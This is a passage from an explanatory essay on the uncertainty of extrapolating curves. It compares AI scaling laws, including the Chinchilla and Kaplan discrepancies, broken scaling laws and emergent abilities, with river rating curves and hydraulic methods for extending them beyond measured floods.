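where n is the number of points, the x_i are their positions and x̄ is the mean position. The band is narrowest at the mean of the data and widens in both directions.

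Suppose a developer has one run at each of 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations. On a logarithmic scale these are 18, 19, 20 and 21. Their mean is 19.5, and their squared deviations from it sum to 5. The standard error is then s√(0.25 + 0.45), or 0.84s, at 10^21 and s√(0.25 + 4.05), or 2.07s, at 10^24. Extrapolating by a factor of 1,000 makes the standard error only about 2.5 times as large.

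The forecast at 10^24 is a weighted sum of the four plotted values, with weights of −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6 from the smallest run to the largest. Errors in the largest and smallest runs therefore affect it most. An error of 1% in the largest run moves the forecast by about 1.6%. If the smallest run's loss is 1% too high, the line becomes steeper and the forecast drops by about 1.1%.

The loss measured in small runs is often too high. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are especially sensitive to hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. With only 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. A developer who tunes the small models carelessly will tend to get a curve that is too steep and a forecast that is too optimistic.

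All of this assumes that the true relation is a straight line on the chosen axes. The curve with a floor of 1.5 is not straight on those axes. If C = 1 stands for 10^18 operations, its exact losses at the same four scales are 3.00, 2.56, 2.25 and 2.03. A straight line fitted to their logarithms, as if there were no floor, fits closely, with an R² of 0.99 and no point missed by more than 1.5%. At 10^24 operations, the line gives a loss of 1.36, with a 95% band from 1.14 to 1.62. The true value is 1.69, which lies outside the band.

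More data of the same kind would make this worse. With 100 runs at each scale instead of one, the band would shrink to between 1.35 and 1.37 but stay centred on the wrong answer. The formula measures how far random scatter could have tilted the line, but the error here comes from fitting a straight line to a curved trend. The only warning sign is that both end points lie above the line and both middle points lie below it.

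Zhao and Ren state this condition for their own band, which holds only for a fixed floor and a true power law. They note that estimating the floor adds uncertainty, which is linked to the uncertainty in the slope. The band also doesn't account for a change of slope beyond the data.

The Chinchilla formula may be only roughly right. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compares it with two flexible machine-learning methods on the Chinchilla data, fitting each to 80% of the runs and predicting the rest. The flexible methods had almost half the formula's mean squared error. Fitting a separate curve for each model size also gave data exponents that mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the formula allows only one value. But the predicted runs were scattered among those used for fitting, so the lower error doesn't show that the flexible methods would predict better at a thousand times the scale.

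### Searching for every curve that fits

An analyst could instead look for all the curves that fit about as well as the best one and see how far apart their forecasts are. In the usual method, an optimizer starts from each guess in a grid of guesses for the constants and makes small improvements until it can find no more. The analyst then keeps only the result with the smallest misfit, which is a total penalty for the gaps between predicted and observed losses.

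Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed a search that covers every combination of the formula's constants within stated limits. They treat these combinations as a box with one dimension for each constant, and rewrite the formula so that raising any constant raises the predicted loss at every observed run. The lowest corner of a box then gives the lowest prediction for each run, and the highest corner gives the highest. If an observed loss lies outside that range, every curve in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the range. Adding up the penalties for these minimum distances gives a lower limit on the misfit of any curve in the box.

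The search discards a box if even this lower limit is too high, and otherwise cuts it in half and tests the halves. To find the highest forecast for a given amount of compute, it works next on the box that could contain the highest forecast. It stops when it reaches a box in which every curve fits well enough. A second search finds the lowest forecast in the same way. Together, the two searches give a band that is certain to contain the forecast of every curve within the chosen tolerance of the best fit.

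Mlodozeniec and Frei first fitted the usual formula, with one floor and one exponent, to ten artificial data points between 10^17 and 10^21 operations, with 2% noise. They found two curves whose misfits differed by less than 0.12%. At 3 × 10^23 operations, 300 times the compute of the largest data point, the two curves differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Among all curves with a misfit within 1% of the minimum, the forecast loss at that scale ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

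They deliberately made the data ambiguous by drawing the points from a curve that has no floor and changes slope partway along. The example shows that a near-perfect fit can leave this much uncertainty, but not how often that happens. On the other hand, a tolerance of 1% is very strict. For an ordinary least-squares fit of three constants to ten points, the usual 95% interval includes curves whose squared error is up to about 80% above the minimum.

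They then examined four published sets of training runs: 123 from Chinchilla, 133 from Meta's Llama 3, 149 from an Apple study and 81 from Delphi, an open project. For each set, they ran the usual method and looked for other curves that fitted the data at least as well as the curve it produced. At 300 times the largest training compute, these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

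These ranges have errors in both directions. The formula for these sets has five constants, and an exhaustive search would have taken more computing than Mlodozeniec and Frei had, so they used a local search that may have missed the most extreme curves. That error can only make the ranges too narrow. But they accepted any curve that fit at least as well as the usual method's answer, whose misfit was 2% to 180% above the smallest possible. Better optimization would therefore rule out some of the curves, and the ranges did generally narrow when they used more starting guesses. The factors of 14 to 146 describe the ambiguity that common practice leaves, and an unknown part of it comes from the optimizer rather than the data.

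The ranges are also not confidence intervals, because the search attaches no probability to the curves it finds. Each data point comes from a single training run, and a repeat with a different random starting point would have given a slightly different loss. The search does not account for this variation.

### The Chinchilla interval

The error band reported for a famous scaling law was far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training data. They estimated that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power a, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power b. For one of their three methods, fitting the formula for L, they reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a and 0.542 to 0.543 for b.

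Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a figure in their paper and refitted the formula. The published constants fit the reconstructed data poorly. The new 80% interval for a was about 0.046 wide, while the published one was 0.001 wide. An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a 46-fold narrower interval needs about 2,100 times as many. Besiroglu and colleagues had about 240 data points, so the published precision would have taken more than 500,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500.

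Besiroglu and colleagues traced both problems to an optimizer that had stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data, refitting the formula to each and measuring how much the constants vary. Their optimizer barely moved from its starting point each time, so the constants hardly varied. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the bootstrap with its own reading of the figure and gets an interval about 0.045 wide. It also reproduces the narrow interval by starting every refit from the finished fit, which is a common shortcut. Hoffmann and colleagues have acknowledged that their interval was too narrow.

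The main conclusion of the Chinchilla paper still holds. Parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, with the exponent a close to 0.5, and the 2026 check agrees. With 1,000 times as much compute, the faulty fit's exponents of 0.454 and 0.542 imply 23 times the parameters and 42 times the data, whereas exponents of 0.5 imply 32 times as much of each. Epoch AI noted in its summary of the re-analysis that the faulty fit disagreed with the Chinchilla paper's other two methods and with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues had used to train Chinchilla. The corrected fit also has a higher floor.

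### Rating curves with a band

Hydrologists have been working on the uncertainty of offset power laws for much longer. In 1970, when they still commonly plotted measurements on logarithmic paper and estimated the constants by eye, Venetis published a method for calculating the constants with standard errors. Hrafnkelsson, Sigurdarson and colleagues (2020) trace the history from there in *Generalization of the power-law rating curve using hydrodynamic theory*. Moyeed and Clarke introduced Bayesian rating curves in 2005. A year later, Reitan and Petersen-Øverleir described the shortcomings of conventional methods for offset power laws and recommended the Bayesian approach.

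A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the constants before seeing the measurements. It then updates the probability of each combination of constants according to how well that combination reproduces the measurements. A computer samples thousands of rating curves according to these updated probabilities. At any stage, the middle 95% of the sampled discharges form a 95% band. If several values of the offset fit the measurements well, the sample includes curves with each of them, and the band is wider where those curves are farther apart.

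Hrafnkelsson and colleagues base their prior on the physics of flow in open channels. In the standard equations, discharge is proportional to A^(x+1)/P^x, where A is the cross-sectional area of the water, P is the length of bed and bank that the water touches, and x is about two-thirds. In a deep slot with vertical walls, A and P both grow roughly in proportion to depth, so the exponent β is close to 1. In a V-shaped channel, A grows with the square of the depth and P grows in proportion to depth, so β is about 2.67. Most natural channels should fall between these values. A prior like this would have helped reveal the forgotten offset in the earlier example, because that line's slope of 3.9 is well above this range.

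They also let the exponent change gradually with the stage, since few channels have the same shape all the way up. This version fitted the measurements better than the plain power law at three of four gauging sites and equally well at the fourth.

The band still depends on the prior being right. WMO's manual includes a real stream whose rating curve has a slope of about 4.3 at low flows, far above 2.67. A feature at one cross-section controls the flow there, instead of a long stretch of channel. An analyst who applied the channel prior to that part of the curve would get a narrow band in the wrong place.

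AI researchers can use the same methods, and some have begun to. Mlodozeniec and Frei mention a 2026 method by Li and colleagues that keeps approximate probabilities for several competing fits and uses them to decide which training run to do next. But AI has no counterpart to the channel equations that would provide a trustworthy prior for the floor. Logic requires only that the floor lie between zero and the lowest loss anyone has observed. In the worked example, the curves with floors of 0 and 1.8 both stayed within 1.5% of the curve with a floor of 1.5 over the whole fitted range, so noisy data would do little to distinguish them. Yet the compute needed for a loss of 1.85 ranged from 2,300 to 3.2 million times that of the smallest run, and the position of a Bayesian band within that range would depend mostly on what the analyst assumed about the floor.

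## Finding the point where the relation changes

A curve that fits its data well can still fail beyond their range, because whatever governs the relation can change. A hydrologist can usually see what will govern it next by looking at the river bank. AI developers have fewer visible signs of a coming change. For about two years, many of them chose model sizes using a slope that came partly from how researchers had set up small training runs.

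### Ledge, channel and flood plain

At low flow, the control is usually a single feature just downstream of the gauge, such as a rock ledge, a gravel bar or a low weir. An observer can often see the water drop as it passes over it. Discharge rises steeply with depth because the flow gets wider as well as deeper and the water approaches the control faster. WMO gives an exponent of more than 2 for almost all such natural controls.

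As the river rises, the water below the ledge rises too, until it covers the ledge and the visible drop disappears. Hydrologists call this drowning. The size, slope and roughness of a long stretch of channel then determine the water level. In a wide channel, the area of the flow is proportional to depth and its speed grows with roughly the two-thirds power of depth, so discharge grows with depth to the power of about 1.67. In real channels, the exponent is usually between 1.3 and 1.8.

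Once the water is over the banks, the flood plain carries part of the flow. The curve bends again, this time so that each extra metre of stage adds more discharge.

The Susquehanna River at Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, changes from the first control to the second as it rises. At low stages, a low weir controls the flow. The exponent is 2.3, and the offset is 0.67 metres, the stage at which water stops flowing over the weir. The weir begins to drown at 1.19 metres. Above that stage, the channel controls the flow, the exponent is 1.3, and the offset is zero.

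Suppose a hydrologist had measured this river only below 1.19 metres and extended the curve to 2 metres. Between those two stages, the weir's formula multiplies the discharge by (1.33/0.52)^2.3, or 8.7, while the channel's formula multiplies it by (2/1.19)^1.3, or about 2. The extended curve would therefore give more than four times the true discharge, though the error would be somewhat smaller in practice because the real change is gradual. Missing the flood plain would instead make the estimate too low, so a hydrologist can't correct for an unknown break by always adjusting estimates in the same direction.

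### Surveying the bank before extending the curve

The shape of the ground determines most of these breaks, and it can be measured before a flood. On Great Trough Creek, also in Pennsylvania, the control is a weir with a notch 0.43 metres deep, and the rating curve changes slope at that same stage. A hydrologist could have predicted this break from a drawing of the weir.

*Extension of Rating Curves at Gauging Stations* (Ramsbottom and Whitlow, 2003), a manual for the Environment Agency in England and Wales, tells hydrologists to survey a cross-section of the river and mark on it the range that each part of the existing curve covers. The drawing shows the stages at which the cross-section changes shape, and therefore where the curve is likely to bend. The manual also recommends visiting the site in flood and talking to staff who have known it for years.

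They use the same drawing to set a limit on extending a curve. They recommend simple extension only up to bankfull, the stage at which the river is about to leave its channel. Above that, water may cross the flood plain or bypass the gauge entirely, so they require a method that accounts for this, such as calculating the flow in the channel and on the flood plain separately. Even below bankfull, they rate simple extension as having a high risk of an inaccurate result.

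New Zealand's national standard, NEMS's *Rating Curves* (2016), applies the same principle to fitting the curve. It requires a survey of the bankfull stage and of the relevant cross-sections out to the full extent of the expected flood. It also states that "any break points must correspond to physical features of the channel". A hydrologist cannot add a bend just because it improves the fit, or accept software's default extension of the curve.

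These limits depend on a place on the bank, not on a fixed multiple of the largest measurement, so a long extension can be reasonable where the survey shows no change higher up the bank. USGS (2007) extended a rating on the Skagit River in Washington State in a straight line to a stage of 69.3 feet, the estimated height of a flood in 1815. It justified this on the grounds that the shape of the channel does not change substantially at the highest stages.

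Refusing to extend a curve also has a drawback. Many ratings in Colorado stop at the highest discharge a crew has measured, according to the Denver area's flood control district (UDFCD, 2015). For this reason, the gauge on Saint Vrain Creek at Lyons failed to deliver critical flow data during the floods of September 2013. Gauges with such ratings can still report the stage accurately during a flood, but they give no discharge when people need it most.

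### The Po beyond its measurements

Di Baldassarre and Montanari extended curves for the Po River from 6,000 to 12,000 cubic metres per second, and their experiment shows how quickly the error can grow. They built a model of the river from 275 surveyed cross-sections and adjusted its roughness until the model reproduced the stages of a major flood in October 2000. At each of 17 cross-sections near Boretto, they fitted an offset power law and a cubic polynomial to 11 simulated pairs of stage and discharge.

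The polynomial did slightly better. These are its average errors across the 17 cross-sections:

| Discharge (cubic metres per second) | Multiple of the largest fitted discharge | Average curve error |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 7,000 | 1.17 | 1.6% |
| 8,000 | 1.33 | 4.7% |
| 9,000 | 1.50 | 9.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.67 | 14.4% |
| 11,000 | 1.83 | 19.9% |
| 12,000 | 2.00 | 26.0% |

Extrapolating to twice the highest discharge in the fitted range produced an error of 26%. The curve fitted best at the top of that range, so the last few points showed no sign of the error beyond it.

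At ordinary flows, other errors matter more than the curve's. A river carries more water at a given stage when it is rising than when it is falling, and plants on the flood plain slow the water more in spring than in autumn. At 6,000 cubic metres per second, the difference between rising and falling water caused an average error of 17% and the plants caused 6%, compared with 0.1% from the curve. At 12,000, the first error had fallen to 5% and the second had risen to 7%, and the extended curve was by far the largest source of error.

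The "true" discharges came from a hydraulic model that treats the flow as one-dimensional, cannot represent the failure of minor levees and assumes a fixed river bed. The 26% is therefore the difference between a fitted curve and the model's output, and a real flood of that size could differ from both.

The main break was probably inside the fitted range rather than just beyond it. Di Baldassarre and Claps (2011), in *A hydraulic study on the applicability of flood rating curves*, put the bankfull discharge of a 16-kilometre stretch in the same area at about 3,000 cubic metres per second. The flood plain contributes much of the flow only above 4,000 or 5,000. A single curve fitted up to 6,000 therefore has to describe both the channel and the beginning of the flood plain, and most of its points come from flows that the channel dominates.

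Di Baldassarre and Claps built separate hydraulic models from surveys made in 1954 and 1968, took points from each at discharges of 500 to 5,000 cubic metres per second, and fitted a power law to each set. Extrapolated to the stage of the levee tops, the 1954 curve gave a discharge of 15,500 and the 1968 curve gave 12,000. The hydraulic models themselves, however, nearly agreed at high flows. Over five surveys between 1954 and 2000, the stage for a given large flood had a standard deviation of only 20 to 30 centimetres.

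The main channel had changed between surveys, but the flood plain, which matters more in a large flood, had changed much less. Changes that affected only ordinary flows had tilted the curve and moved its flood estimate by 3,500 cubic metres per second. Fitting a second segment for the higher flows would have suited the 1968 data better, but only three points were high enough to use.

### How small runs misled developers about model size

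AI developers had a similar problem with small training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI studied models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that developers should use most of any increase in compute to train larger models. They found that the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73. With 1,000 times the compute, a developer would make the model about 155 times larger but train it on only 6.5 times as much text.

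Developers then built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues overturned Kaplan's advice when they found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data, with about the same compute. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests and scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

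Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had used an unsuitable schedule for lowering the learning rate during training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and changed one element at a time. They found that the schedule was not essential to explaining the discrepancy and identified three other causes, which all distorted the smallest runs most.

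One was that Kaplan's team left out the compute used by a network's last layer, which calculates a score for every possible next token. In a transformer with four layers, each 256 numbers wide, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the last layer has 12.9 million parameters and the other processing layers have 3.1 million. Leaving out the last layer omits about 80% of the compute per token in this model, but less than half a percent in one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. The team therefore underestimated the compute used by very small models and the best model size at low compute budgets, which made the slope too steep.

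Another cause was the warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Kaplan's team warmed up for 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens in total. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should train on 200 million tokens, so its training would end an eighth of the way through the warm-up. The remaining cause was tuning, because settings such as the batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments) need different values at different scales. When Porian and colleagues corrected all three causes, their results closely matched Chinchilla's.

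In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed that the Chinchilla law was true and simulated a study at Kaplan's smaller scale, counting parameters as Kaplan did. The simulation gave an exponent close to Kaplan's. With parameters counted this way, the relation is a gentle curve, so a slope measured at its lower end does not hold at larger scales.

In this case, the break came more from the experiment than from any change in how networks learn. A developer can check for such effects before forecasting by calculating what share of compute the last layer takes, or what share of a run the warm-up occupies, at both the smallest scale and the target scale. If the share differs greatly between the two, the small runs are probably a poor guide to the slope.

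### Scaling laws with breaks

A scaling law can include a break explicitly. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed such a formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. With one break, and compute C as the input, it is

$$L = E + b\,C^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{C}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}$$

The break is at d. When C is far below d, the bracket is nearly 1, and the formula reduces to the usual power law with exponent c₀. When C is far above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and a smaller f gives a sharper bend. Each further break adds another bracket with its own three constants.

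The formula also shows why no fitting method can recover d or c₁ from runs before the break on which they have almost no effect. Suppose the exponent falls from 0.15 to 0.05 (c₁ = −0.10) with a fairly sharp bend (f = 0.25). At half the compute of the break, the part of the loss above the floor is only 0.15% higher than it would be with no break, which is too small a difference to detect if repeated runs differ by a percent or so. It is 26% higher at ten times the compute of the break and 58% higher at a hundred times.

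A gradual bend gives more warning. With f = 1, the difference is already about 1% at a tenth of the compute at the break and 4% at half. But a curve that slowly flattens looks much like a curve with a higher floor, so a developer might notice the bend and still misread it.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to several inputs at once, such as parameters, training steps and the amount of distinct text. It added terms for effects that can reverse the trend, including overfitting, where a model learns the particulars of its training data and does worse on new text. On Hoffmann and colleagues' own data, the new formula's typical error on held-out larger runs was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the Chinchilla formula. On models trained repeatedly on the same text, its error was 0.8%, compared with about 6% for an earlier formula designed for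 that case. The new formula gave the best extrapolation on eight of nine language tasks and 14 of 23 image tasks.

A simplified version of the formula had an error of 0.44% on the Chinchilla data, so most of the improvement there did not need the full formula. Allowing a formula to bend is also not enough to make it accurate. With enough breaks, all the versions that Caballero and colleagues compared can approximate any continuous curve, but the one with breaks and no floor had an error of about 30% on one set of common-sense questions. The Chinchilla formula's error was 5% and the full formula's was 1.2%. Building in facts about how training behaves, such as the existence of a floor, improved the results. New Zealand's rule that a break must match a feature of the channel rests on similar reasoning.

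Caballero and colleagues choose the number of breaks by setting aside some of the larger runs in the fitted range and checking which number predicts them best. This guards against adding breaks that only fit noise, but it cannot find a break that lies beyond all the runs. Even in a simulation with no noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, extrapolating past a break worked only if some of the fitted points were close enough to it.

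### Scores that jump

Some apparent breaks come from how researchers score a test. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. GPT-3 models, for instance, did little better than chance at simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply.

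Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the score. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of an error on each token, and that errors are independent:

| Compute, as a multiple of the smallest run | Error per token | Fully correct answers |
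|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 20% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 60% |

The error per token falls steadily, but the share of correct answers looks like zero for the first two runs and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only for picking the right option.

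This is a strong argument about forecasting, because a developer who tracks the error per token can predict the jump in correct answers. It is weaker support for the claim that nothing important happens suddenly, because people who use a model for arithmetic need the whole answer to be right, so the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for them.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in models of 22 million to 8 billion parameters, trained to predict what a robot's cameras will see after it moves. The prediction error fell smoothly with compute, but only models trained with more than 10^22 operations could solve simulated tasks that involved handling objects. On real robots, smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were holding. A task of several steps fails if any step fails, as in the ten-token problem.

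The part of the loss above the floor in *RoboJEPA*'s smooth curve follows C^(α − γ ln C) rather than a plain power law, so the slope on logarithmic axes is α − 2γ ln C and changes by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. Zholus and colleagues report that this formula predicts well beyond the runs used to fit it, but it cannot hold indefinitely. If the improvement is slowing, the formula eventually predicts that the loss will rise with more compute, and if the improvement is speeding up, the slope steepens without limit.

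Some jumps remain after a change of score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores. A clearer case is an artificial puzzle called sparse parity, which Caballero and colleagues used in their tests. The network receives 40 binary digits and has to determine whether an odd or even number of four particular digits are ones, without being told which four. Knowing any three of them doesn't help, because the fourth can always flip the answer. For the first few hundred training steps neither the loss nor the error rate visibly improves, and then both fall, so switching between those two scores would not turn the jump into a steady decline.

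A jump in a benchmark score is weak evidence of a break in the underlying ability, though some breaks may be real. To test a jump, researchers can score the same task on a continuous scale and see whether the jump disappears.

### Running out of text and changing the training method

The supply of text offers the closest AI parallel to a river bank. The usual scaling laws assume that every token is new. Once a developer has used all the suitable text, further training has to repeat it, and repetition is worth less. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated how much less. If a model makes k passes over U distinct tokens, the passes are worth the following number of new tokens:

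$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + r\left(1 - e^{-(k-1)/r}\right)\right]$$

They estimated r at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, so little is lost. Forty passes are worth only about 15 times the original, and no number of passes can be worth more than 16 times. The relation changes gradually over a wide range of compute.

A forecaster can estimate where that bend begins from the amount of text available for training. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Assuming 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter per token, training on D tokens takes 0.3 × D² operations. One pass over the whole stock would therefore take about 3 × 10^28 operations, with a range from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29.

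Squaring turns a tenfold uncertainty about the text into a hundredfold uncertainty about the compute. A hydrologist would expect a much more precise survey of a river bank. Developers can also shift the point where the relation changes by using images, writing synthetic text or training smaller models on more data than the 20-token rule suggests.

A change of training method breaks the relation in a different way. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the Chinchilla formula describes the resulting loss. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The loss on ordinary text no longer measures what the training is meant to improve, so forecasters cannot extend the pretraining curve to cover reinforcement learning.

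The developer decides when to make this change and so knows exactly where the break is, but predicting the curve beyond it is difficult. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) described reinforcement learning with S-shaped curves that level off at a ceiling, rather than the power law used for pretraining. The height of that ceiling is hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. A hydrologist who builds a standard weir also knows where the relation will change, and can predict the new relation with a formula based on laboratory tests. The developer has to learn the new curve from runs with the new method.

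Breaks that arise inside the network are the hardest to find in advance. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that a network learning sparse parity makes steady progress while its loss is flat. Its weights gradually come to favour the right digits, and a suitable measurement of them shows the improvement well before the loss moves. However, the researchers could design that measurement because they had written the puzzle and already knew which four digits mattered.

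## Extending the curve with knowledge from outside the data

Hydrologists prefer to extend a rating curve using the shape of the channel and the laws of physics, not just a formula fitted to the discharge measurements. A survey can give the channel's shape up to the flood mark, and the laws of physics hold for floods that nobody has measured, so these methods leave much less to extrapolate.

### The conveyance-slope method

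This method splits the discharge into two factors:

$$Q = K\sqrt{S}, \qquad K = \frac{A R^{2/3}}{n}$$

K is the conveyance, a measure of how much water the channel can carry at a given slope. It depends on the area of the flow, A; the roughness coefficient, n; and R, which is A divided by the length of bed and bank that the water touches. S is the energy slope, which is usually close to the slope of the water surface.

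Following WMO's manual, the hydrologist surveys the cross-section, estimates the roughness n, and calculates the conveyance K for every stage up to the flood peak. Dividing each measured discharge by K at the same stage and squaring the result gives the slope S. The hydrologist then plots S against stage, extends that curve to the peak, and multiplies K by the square root of S at the peak to get the discharge.

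Conveyance increases greatly between an ordinary flow and a flood, but hydrologists can calculate most of that increase from the survey. They only have to extrapolate the slope, which tends to level off near the slope of the river bed at high stages.

The manual's example is the Klamath River at Somes Bar, California, where measurements defined the slope up to a stage of 9 metres and the flood peaked at 20. The extended curve gives a slope of 0.00095 at the peak, or 95 centimetres per kilometre, and WMO considers it highly unlikely that this is wrong by more than 10%. Discharge depends on the square root of the slope, which halves the error, so the discharge should be within about 5%. A hydrologist who knew only that the rating curve had an offset of zero and an exponent in the usual range for channels, 1.3 to 1.8, could estimate only that the discharge at 20 metres was between 2.8 and 4.2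 times the discharge at 9 metres.

A wrong value of n does little harm. If it makes K 10% too high at every stage, the square root of S comes out about 10% too low, and the errors cancel. They don't cancel if the roughness changes above the measured range, for example where the water reaches trees on the upper banks.

The 5% is a judgement about how far the slope curve could bend, not a test result. WMO also warns that conditions on the Klamath were ideal and that the example may mislead readers about the method's general accuracy. The method assumes that one cross-section represents a long stretch of river, which rules out many gauges at bridges, where the channel narrows. The slope becomes strictly constant only in a long, straight, uniform channel, and hardly any natural channel is like that. If the slope is still changing at the highest measurement, the hydrologist has to use a topographic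 map to guess where it will settle.

*Quantifying peak discharges for historical floods* (Cook, 1987) gives errors of 10–25% for the slope-area method, even for recent floods in good conditions. That method uses the same equation, but without discharge measurements to offset a bad estimate of the roughness.

### Step-backwater modelling

Step-backwater modelling doesn't need one cross-section to stand for the whole river. A crew surveys several cross-sections downstream of the gauge and chooses roughness coefficients for each. The hydrologist picks a discharge, assumes a stage at the downstream end, and works upstream one section at a time. In simplified form, the energy at the upper section (u) must equal the energy at the lower one (d) plus whatever the water lost in between:

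$$h_u + \frac{v_u^2}{2g} = h_d + \frac{v_d^2}{2g} + \text{losses}$$

Here h is the water level, v is the speed of the water and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Most of the losses come from friction. The upper water level also affects the speed and the friction, so a computer tries different levels until the two sides of the equation are equal. The level it finds at the gauge gives one point on the rating curve, and repeating the calculation for other discharges gives the other points.

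The starting stage is often a guess, but in most rivers an error in it shrinks with distance upstream. In *Definition of Stage-Discharge Relation in Natural Channels by Step-Backwater Analysis*, Bailey and Ray (1966) ran the calculation for Big Knob Creek in North Carolina at a flow of 400 cubic feet per second. They used four starting stages between 2 and 5 feet, and all four runs gave a stage of 8 feet at the gauge.

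Bailey and Ray tested the method for USGS at 28 gauges, on rivers draining from 5 to 8,550 square miles. They fixed every roughness coefficient before calculating any water levels, then compared the results with rating curves based on current-meter measurements. The standard deviation of the differences was +19% and −16%, with little overall bias. Agreement tended to improve at higher flows. They thought that most of the error came from the choice of roughness.

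The comparison stopped at the highest discharge measured at each gauge, so it didn't directly test the calculation on larger floods. But the calculation used no discharge measurements, so the whole curve was a prediction. Hydrologists usually have some measurements, and WMO advises them to adjust the roughness until the model reproduces the highest ones before they calculate larger flows. This should reduce the error if the roughness stays similar at higher water levels.

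An extension based on an equation from physics can still be inaccurate. Ramsbottom and Whitlow tell hydrologists to choose a method mainly by whether its hydraulics are correct for the site. They rate the risk of inaccurate results as high for both simple extension and the slope-area method, medium for one- and two-dimensional computer models, and low for three-dimensional models. The better models cost far more. At 2003 prices, a simple extension cost at most about £2,000 and took less than a day, whereas a three-dimensional model cost £12,000 to £40,000 and could take two weeks or more.

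Conservation of mass provides another check. Water that enters a stretch of river must either flow out or add to the water stored there. Hydrologists can therefore use records from several gauges during a flood to find a discharge that is inconsistent with the others.

### Does built-in physics help a neural network?

A neural network can learn to predict river flow from past weather without any equations for how water moves. Two groups have added physics to such a network to see whether it extrapolates better, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

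Baste and colleagues trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) on Swiss river basins. The network reads a year of daily weather in order and keeps a running memory of it. They also built a hybrid, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional hydrological model that conserves water. For 201 very wet days, they replaced the actual rain with estimates of the rain expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years.

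In the three one-day events with the most runoff, rainfall rose by 39% between the 50-year and 300-year storms. The hybrid's predicted discharge rose by 51%, while the plain network's rose by only 6%. Hydrologists expect a larger share of the rain to run off in a bigger storm because more of the ground is already saturated, but the plain network predicted a smaller share.

Part of the reason is a ceiling on the network's output, which is a weighted sum of 64 numbers that each lie between −1 and 1. Once training has fixed the weights, the predicted discharge can't exceed the equivalent of 73 millimetres of water a day over the whole basin. In tests it never went above 60 millimetres, even with an unrealistic 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days. The largest flood in the training data was 183 millimetres a day, so the network could not reproduce the largest floods it was trained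 on. A network with four times as many units, trained on American basins as well, reached 110, but the largest flood in its training data was 299.

The plain network was nonetheless the better model on real weather from years outside the training period. Its median score was 0.84, against 0.79 for the hybrid, on a standard measure of fit where 1 is perfect. It also had the smaller error on the same 201 wet days when given the rain that actually fell. Nobody has observed how these rivers would respond to the artificial storms, so the hybrid's predictions for those storms are more plausible but unverified.

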